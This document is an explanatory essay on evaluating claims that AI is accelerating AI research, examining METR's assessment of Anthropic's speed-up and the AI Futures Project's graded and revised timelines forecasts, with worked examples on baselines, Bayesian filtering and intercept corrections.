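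METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. An outsider could hardly have established this from the few compute figures that companies disclose. Training compute kept growing and presumably kept adding to progress, but METR's finding is only that its growth rate doesn't explain the acceleration. Other inputs still could, such as compute for experiments, better data and better ideas from people.

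Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the staff polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company. METR had made related criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. The interviews were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret.

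### Three choices that move the estimate

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the uncertainty within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices, so at least one defensible choice shows almost no acceleration.

A speed-up is a ratio, so a low baseline raises it as much as fast recent growth does. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the recent growth rate is right and the baseline explains the whole gap, Anthropic's earlier progress was about 36% faster than its scores suggested (1.9 ÷ 1.4 = 1.36).

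The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is progress at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. However, METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the general rate before October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that, the figure would be only 1.6.

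The break date matters most if progress came in a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd estimated that Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two months. The table uses a hypothetical index that rises 1 point a month from April 2024 to October 2026, apart from a single jump of 4 extra points in April 2026. It compares average growth before and after three possible break dates.

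| Break date | Growth before, points a month | Growth after, points a month | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.3× |
| Just before the jump | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.7× |
| Just after the jump | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.9× |

An analyst could report either a large speed-up or a slight slowdown, even though the underlying rate never changed. Todd's estimate also suggests that one jump doesn't fully explain the speed-up. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, 12 months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before. The Mythos jump accounts for about 4 of those 11 extra months, so either the jump was bigger than Todd thought or growth also sped up.

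Later models can help distinguish a jump from a faster trend. After a jump, new models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, while under a faster trend the gap between them and the old trend line should keep growing. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was only a jump at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document Anthropic published with the model), to METR's 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October.

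These additional models are useful evidence if the analyst dates them the same way as the older ones. Suppose models normally come out two months after training ends. If the analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, 14 months of progress will appear to fit into 12, and a constant rate will look like a speed-up of 1.17 times.

### The rival explanations

A new training method can produce fast progress while scaling it up still adds little to total compute. In reinforcement learning, a company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and this took a small share of training compute when reasoning models first appeared. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10 increases the total by only 9%. Raising it from 10 to 100 increases the total by 83%, and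 raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. The first tenfold increase could therefore bring a large gain in capability without a visible acceleration in total compute.

METR's finding about compute does not by itself rule out this explanation. METR had compute data for separate domains, so it could look for such a shift, and it lists non-AI research progress as a factor it may have underweighted. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. An earlier passage posted by the Hacker News user andsoitis, apparently from Anthropic's April system card for Mythos, seems to support this. It attributes the acceleration at that time to research advances people had made without much help from AI. METR's 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, so the two accounts are compatible if AI's share grew over the year.

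The speed-up may also be confined to tasks a computer can check, which was one reading of Epoch AI's WeirdML result. METR lists the index's focus on such tasks as a reason the acceleration may be overestimated. This possibility bears more on which tasks sped up than on whether AI caused the speed-up. AI could have doubled the pace on programming problems while the pace on open-ended work hardly changed. A forecaster could then correctly credit AI with the acceleration and still be wrong to extend it to all jobs.

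METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Todd had noticed that Anthropic was behind on Epoch AI's index before Mythos and might simply have caught up. That kind of fast growth ends when a company catches up with the leaders.

METR also lists errors in the other direction. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text, some growth rates have risen further recently, more automation could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A forecaster who considers only the reasons for a lower estimate would also be biased.

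### How large AI's effect on researchers would have to be

Attributing a speed-up to AI is more convincing if AI's effect is large enough to produce it. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Suppose that training compute and better software each used to supply half of progress. If compute's contribution hasn't changed, doubling the total requires software to progress three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally in a simple economic model and experimental compute gets no extra boost, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 3² = 9 times as fast.

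Cotra settles on about 10 times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported. Applying the same formula to METR's full range, before any adjustment for harder ideas, makes the agreement look weaker.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
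| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

Almost any answer from the staff would have fallen between 2.6 and 25. Such answers may also be too high. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos sped them up about 4 times, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5. If the staff exaggerated by the same proportion in October, 12 becomes 4.5, and the formula gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. AI's effect would still be large, but it would not double the rate of progress.

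Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the same quantity from public data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Under Cotra's assumptions, a labour speed-up of 2 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and AI systems can easily write code that is longer than necessary. His calculation is still useful because readers can change its assumptions.

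### Why inside evidence can justify the attribution

METR's reading draws its strength from access, because an investigator inside a company may be able to observe parts of the residual directly, such as how much a new algorithm saves in a controlled training run, who developed it, and how much of the work AI agents did. Such evidence can pass the tests for a borrowed value because it comes from outside the benchmark trend and could have pointed to a different cause. For example, the records might have shown that the gains came mostly from people's ideas and that AI had only written routine code.

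METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on compute. According to uncutnews.ch, most of the staff on the project now believe in the doubling, though uncertainty and disagreement remain within the team. Their change of mind is some evidence that the redacted material was persuasive, but even those who saw it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

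Anthropic's August risk report shows how much access can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

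A reader who trusts METR can therefore reasonably give its judgment more weight than a residual computed from public scores. But METR's reasons are mostly secret, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Its staff depend on companies for future access, and the company under review chose what they could publish. The finding that AI is the main current cause is harder to check than the finding that scores rose faster, because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

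### Observations that would separate the explanations

If reinforcement learning scaled from a low base explains the speed-up, progress should slow once that training takes up a large share of compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted this for 2026 or 2027. If AI is the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up further after that point, even if compute grows no faster. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, which Anthropic could publish as a rough percentage without revealing its methods.

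Retesting old and new models under the same conditions would show whether the baseline was too slow. If Claude models from 2024 score much higher with modern tools and prompts than they did at release, part of the measured acceleration came from how the early models were tested. To test for a bias towards checkable tasks, researchers could give the same models open-ended work and have people grade it without knowing which model produced it. A doubling that appears only on automatically graded tasks would suggest that the speed-up is limited to checkable work.

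The most direct test of whether AI caused a speed-up is a randomized experiment. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep last year's model, then compare how much each team's work reduces the compute needed for a given result. The experiment would have to last long enough for ideas to turn into measurable savings, and a company racing competitors may be unwilling to slow half its teams. It would still be much better evidence than asking people how productive they feel, because new methods, compute and company-wide hiring would affect both groups.

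### What an outside reader can check

Readers can reproduce the part of the trend that depends on released models, move the break date, and check whether the result holds without Mythos. They can compare Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's, which covers more companies. When Anthropic releases the models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, other organisations can test them too. A year of growth at 1.9 times the old rate yields about six more months of old-rate progress than a year at 1.4 times, which may be enough to show up in independent scores.

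ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis would help outsiders most if it dated all models the same way, gave results for several baselines, and reported how much of the speed-up remains after removing the gains that people made without AI.

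## Judging a forecast that missed and was revised

When new evidence contradicts a forecast, the forecaster usually publishes a revision, which nearly always fits that evidence. The fit shows little, because the forecaster had already seen the evidence. A reader can learn more by checking whether the forecaster scored the miss using probabilities published beforehand, and whether evidence other than the miss identified its cause. A reader can also check whether the revision makes a new dated prediction and gives a wider range.

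The AI Futures Project is a good case because it publishes its forecasts every few months and admits its misses. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026, five days after METR released its assessment of Anthropic. By then the group had been grading its earlier work for most of the year.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

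In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. The result is a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. One can work out such a multiplier as

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that level by October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

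The overall grade was about 65%, but it depended on how the group averaged the results. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. The mean over the 15 individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The group preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than direct signs of capability. That is a fair reason, though it would be more convincing if the group had given it before seeing the results.

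The grade also depends on the version of the forecast used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the forecasters' graph. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted a rise to 85%.

To turn a grade into a date, the forecasters divide the scenario's remaining time by the pace of progress relative to the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

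By August the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, and the group used 75% to estimate dates. The grade may have risen partly because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The largest remaining error was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI. In the comments, a member of the group suggested that they should perhaps have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the grade and made the forecast dates earlier.

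The grade is valuable because the group made the predictions before the outcomes. But the multiplier is a residual, and using it to predict when a takeoff will happen assumes that events nobody has yet observed will be late by the same proportion as benchmark scores and company revenues.

### The model that replaced AI 2027's

In December 2025 the group replaced its original equations with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. In the first stage AI automates coding, in the second it automates research taste (the judgment needed to choose good experiments), and in the third research speeds up until it produces superintelligence. The stages form a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research as effective compute grows, which makes effective compute grow faster.

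The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute this requires. The first version used METR's time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

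They assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, which gives a simple formula:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months. The table changes one of his values at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

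| Change | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The 5-month doubling time shows how the group sets such values. In surveys, the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos had arrived ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, sensed that growth was slower. In an input table, this value would count as judged.

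The full model divides coding into tasks of varying difficulty and has three free terms at this stage. Today's uplift fixes the first. The second describes how the difficulties are spread, which determines whether automation comes nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of hard tasks. The third is the level of capability at which AI can do all the tasks. In the uplift version, the forecaster enters the current growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates that level. In the other two versions, the forecaster reads the level off a trend in either time horizons or company revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI.

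Each author chose weights for the three methods. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave him nearly the same date "independently", which made him slightly more confident. The agreement should not have added much to his confidence, because he had guessed the parameters for all three methods and all three fed into the same simulation. The authors acknowledged that they might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. They disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his own uplift values.

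### A one-in-25 outcome

The August post included probability distributions for later milestones, including the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's distribution was the most aggressive, with a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, but it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026.

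Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a speed-up of 1.7, which is what METR's figure of 1.9 gives if AI is credited with 80% of the extra progress. They put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though three months earlier they had judged reality to be behind it. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of progress, as the original model assumed, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast.

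The group scored the miss itself by publishing the 4% chance that its August model had given the outcome. Readers can use that figure to work out how much less confidence to place in the model. Suppose a reader had thought the August model and a rival equally credible, and the rival had given the same outcome a 30% chance. The odds are now 30 to 4 in the rival's favor, so the August model's credibility falls from 50% to about 12%.

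There are two reasons not to reject the model outright. Even if a model is sound, an outcome it gives a 4% chance will happen about once in 25 tries. METR's estimate is also uncertain. At the bottom of its range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected for the year.

The blogger Zvi points out that six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In a later post, he argued that many of the forecasts revised in November should have been revised sooner. This is a reasonable criticism of any forecaster who moves a date by years after a single report, whether or not the new date is right.

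### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues then left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7. In the median remaining run, the SAR arrives in February 2027.

Filtering of this kind is a legitimate way to update on evidence. It is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(settings | evidence) = P(evidence | settings) × P(settings) ÷ P(evidence)

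Suppose the model produced 1,000 runs, 900 with slow settings and 100 with fast ones, and that 9 of the slow runs and 28 of the fast ones reached 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that reached 1.7 raises the share with fast settings from 10% to 76% (28 of 37). If the speed-up is real and one of these settings is close to the truth, the reader should now favor the fast ones.

However, filtering cannot test the model. The remaining runs match METR's figure because the forecaster discarded all the others, and they would match just as well if only one run in a million had reached 1.7. The number that counts against the model is P(evidence), which in this example is 37 out of 1,000, or 3.7%. Bayes' rule divides by it so that the probabilities of the remaining settings add up to 100%, and after that it no longer appears in the forecast.

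In the remaining runs, the speed-up also has to come from causes the model includes. If part of it came from a one-off advance that METR had mistakenly credited to AI, the filtered forecast would still count that part as automation and project further acceleration from it.

The group tried a second filter that required a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the dates later. In runs that match only the November figure, the speed-up typically grows faster than these two figures imply. With both figures, the excess over 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. That growth rate depends heavily on the November estimate. The next table shows the rate for METR's central estimate and both ends of its range, with AI's share held at 80%.

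| METR's overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Doubling time of the excess since May |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.2 months |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 months |

Weighting each run by how well it fits METR's whole range would be safer than requiring 1.7, and it would keep more of the slower runs in the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the SAR later.

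| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| AI research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

They also cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the later date assumes that the staff's reports are accurate, and the earlier one assumes that there was no meaningful automation a year ago.

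The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets further automation speed up progress, while the research-taste extrapolation holds the pace constant. The runs that remain after filtering also start from better research taste, which in the median case already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026.

The five methods' agreement on roughly 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered runs to judge which of its settings were plausible. The last two extrapolations and one version of the uplift calculation all depend on Anthropic's reports about its own work.

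### Adding back the last error

Economic forecasters have long had a simpler way to deal with a recent miss, called an intercept correction. They add the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that this can improve forecasts after a sudden change in the economy, even when the forecaster doesn't know what changed.

To see why, take a series that varies randomly around a constant average, with variance σ². The average then jumps by δ, and the model doesn't include the jump. Without a correction, every later forecast misses by δ plus the new noise. With the correction, the forecaster removes δ but also carries the last period's noise into the forecast. The mean squared errors are

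without the correction: δ² + σ²

with the correction: 2σ²

The correction therefore helps when δ² is greater than σ². If δ is 3 and σ is 1, it reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2. If the miss was only noise, it doubles the error from 1 to 2. Using the average error from m periods after a jump would lower the corrected forecast's mean squared error to σ²(1 + 1/m), but a forecaster who has a single assessment of a single company can't do this.

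The correction is useful because the jump persists. It would work equally well whether the jump was caused by a tax, a war or a change in how statisticians count, so its success is not evidence for any particular explanation.

Extrapolating AI's recent rate of progress is a similar approach. The forecaster accepts that progress is faster than the model predicted and assumes that it will stay that fast. This is a sensible response to an unexplained miss, provided the speed-up isn't mostly measurement error. The filtered model assumes more, since the speed-up keeps growing in its runs. If progress continues at November's rate, the simple extrapolation will have done well, but the result won't support the filtered model's mechanism.

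### Looking for the cause

Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong parameter values or a flaw in the model's structure had caused the miss. They had some leading candidates but described the analysis as highly preliminary and said they could not reach strong conclusions. They therefore revised the forecast before they had established why it missed. Several changes could restore the fit, including a higher current uplift, faster growth in uplift or faster improvement in research taste. These changes imply different things for 2027, so a match with November's figure can't determine which one is right.

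Evidence about research taste may help. Halstead reported in August that in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This fits the filtered runs, in which AI systems have good research taste by September. But the results were unpublished, and taste on checkable problems may not carry over to choosing a research direction. Faster improvement in taste may also not be enough to explain the miss, because Kokotajlo already expected taste to improve faster than his colleagues did, and his distribution still gave 1.7 less than a 4% chance.

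The reassessment of Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors forecast identified a cause of the error more convincingly. In 2023 Davidson extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox graded Davidson's version in 2025 against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. The essay concludes, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. The 200% figure is disputed, but checking each input separately showed where most of the error lay.

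A forecaster can also identify an error by naming a quantity that others can measure again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects its author's earlier prediction that AI's 50% time horizon would be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and it points readers to the post that contained the prediction. The time horizon turned out to be around 20 times as long. Anyone with suitable tasks can repeat the comparison, and the correction doesn't require changing an unrelated part of the forecast.

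The bug in the AI 2027 code was an even clearer cause, because the formula would have been wrong whatever the next model scored.

### What would test the revised forecast

The main milestones are hard to observe. Whether a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI is a hypothetical question, and an outsider may not learn the answer. The forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If one happens, the group could reasonably say that a late SAR doesn't count against its forecast. It should state in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast and who will decide whether one has happened.

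With that caveat, these are the main dated predictions:

- By the end of 2026, the AI 2027 scenario has a leading company with $55 billion in yearly revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, software research running 1.9 times as fast because of AI, and, on a central run of the original model, an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. These test the scenario's pace, not the revised model.
- By the end of February 2027, the filtered model gives about even odds that an SAR exists.
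- By the end of 2027, all the authors think an SAR is more likely than not. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work.
- By mid-2028, an SAR should exist even on the slowest of the simple extrapolations.

A better test would use the quantity that the August model got wrong. If the excess speed-up keeps growing as it did between May and November, the AI-driven speed-up will reach about 3.5 times by May 2027. Over the six months to May 2027, companies would then make as much progress as in about 14 months at the historical rate, compared with 10 if the speed-up stayed at 1.7. A second METR assessment might detect that difference. The group could improve the test by publishing the range of speed-ups that its filtered runs give for May 2027 before anyone knows the outcome.

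The revised range should also be wider than the old one. If the August distribution was roughly bell-shaped, 1.7 was at least 1.75 standard deviations above its centre. Widening the distribution by a factor of 1.75 would have raised the probability of the outcome from 4% to about 16%. Filtering usually narrows the distribution instead, because it removes the runs furthest from the latest observation.

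The group's past revisions also indicate how wide the range should be. The December 2025 model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor did. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, since a forecaster who always moves the same way should have moved further the first time. But when medians shift by a year or more within months, a range for the final date should allow for several more shifts of that size.

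In August, two of the three authors allowed for errors they could not foresee. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, while Lifland moved his own dates later. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. This seems too confident for a model whose forecast had just missed for unknown reasons. Zvi is more cautious. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

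### Acting on a model that nobody has validated

Lifland and colleagues concluded that companies should urgently pause or slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This raises the question of how much support a model needs before people act on it, which titotal and the group had already argued over in 2025.

titotal wanted "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone made decisions based on a model's predictions, and thought the AI 2027 model had neither. He declined to offer a rival model, because he expected it to be shaky too and thought that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and advised against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast was badly wrong.

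In its reply, the AI Futures Project argued that people who refuse to use a model still have to make a forecast. Lifland gave the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years and has benefits spread over a career. Someone who ignores AI has in effect assumed that it will arrive late or change little, while someone who avoids all long commitments has assumed that it could arrive soon. Writing the assumption down as a probability at least lets other people question it. The group considered its model one of the best available and thought intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone. It compared its work to military wargames, which nobody expects to predict a war exactly.

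The group also agreed with titotal about robust plans, but pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't determine what to prepare for. Two people can both be extremely uncertain about when advanced AI will arrive, yet one who spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years has almost no reason to prepare for the next five, while one who gives some weight to AI companies' own short forecasts has a strong reason to.

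The miss in November gives some support to each side. Because the group had an explicit model, readers could see how surprised it was, which a vague expectation of rapid progress would not have shown. A model can be useful in this way even if it is inaccurate. But it can also be the best model available and still give dates too unreliable for some decisions. Anyone who made an irreversible choice because the December 2025 forecast gave later dates, or because the November 2026 forecast gave earlier ones, would have relied on dates that could move by years.

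How much validation a model needs therefore depends on the decision. If one of two careers is better whether an SAR arrives in 2027 or 2035, the model's accuracy hardly matters to someone choosing between them. A modest probability of an SAR in 2027 can be enough to justify preparing safeguards early, and several methods and some of the model's critics support such a probability. Zvi, who doubts the group's central date, thinks a plan is equally bad whether it needs more time than 2027 allows or fails if the crucial events come later. An action that is worthwhile only if an SAR arrives by February 2027 would depend on the filtered model being right, and nobody has yet tested that model on data it did not use.
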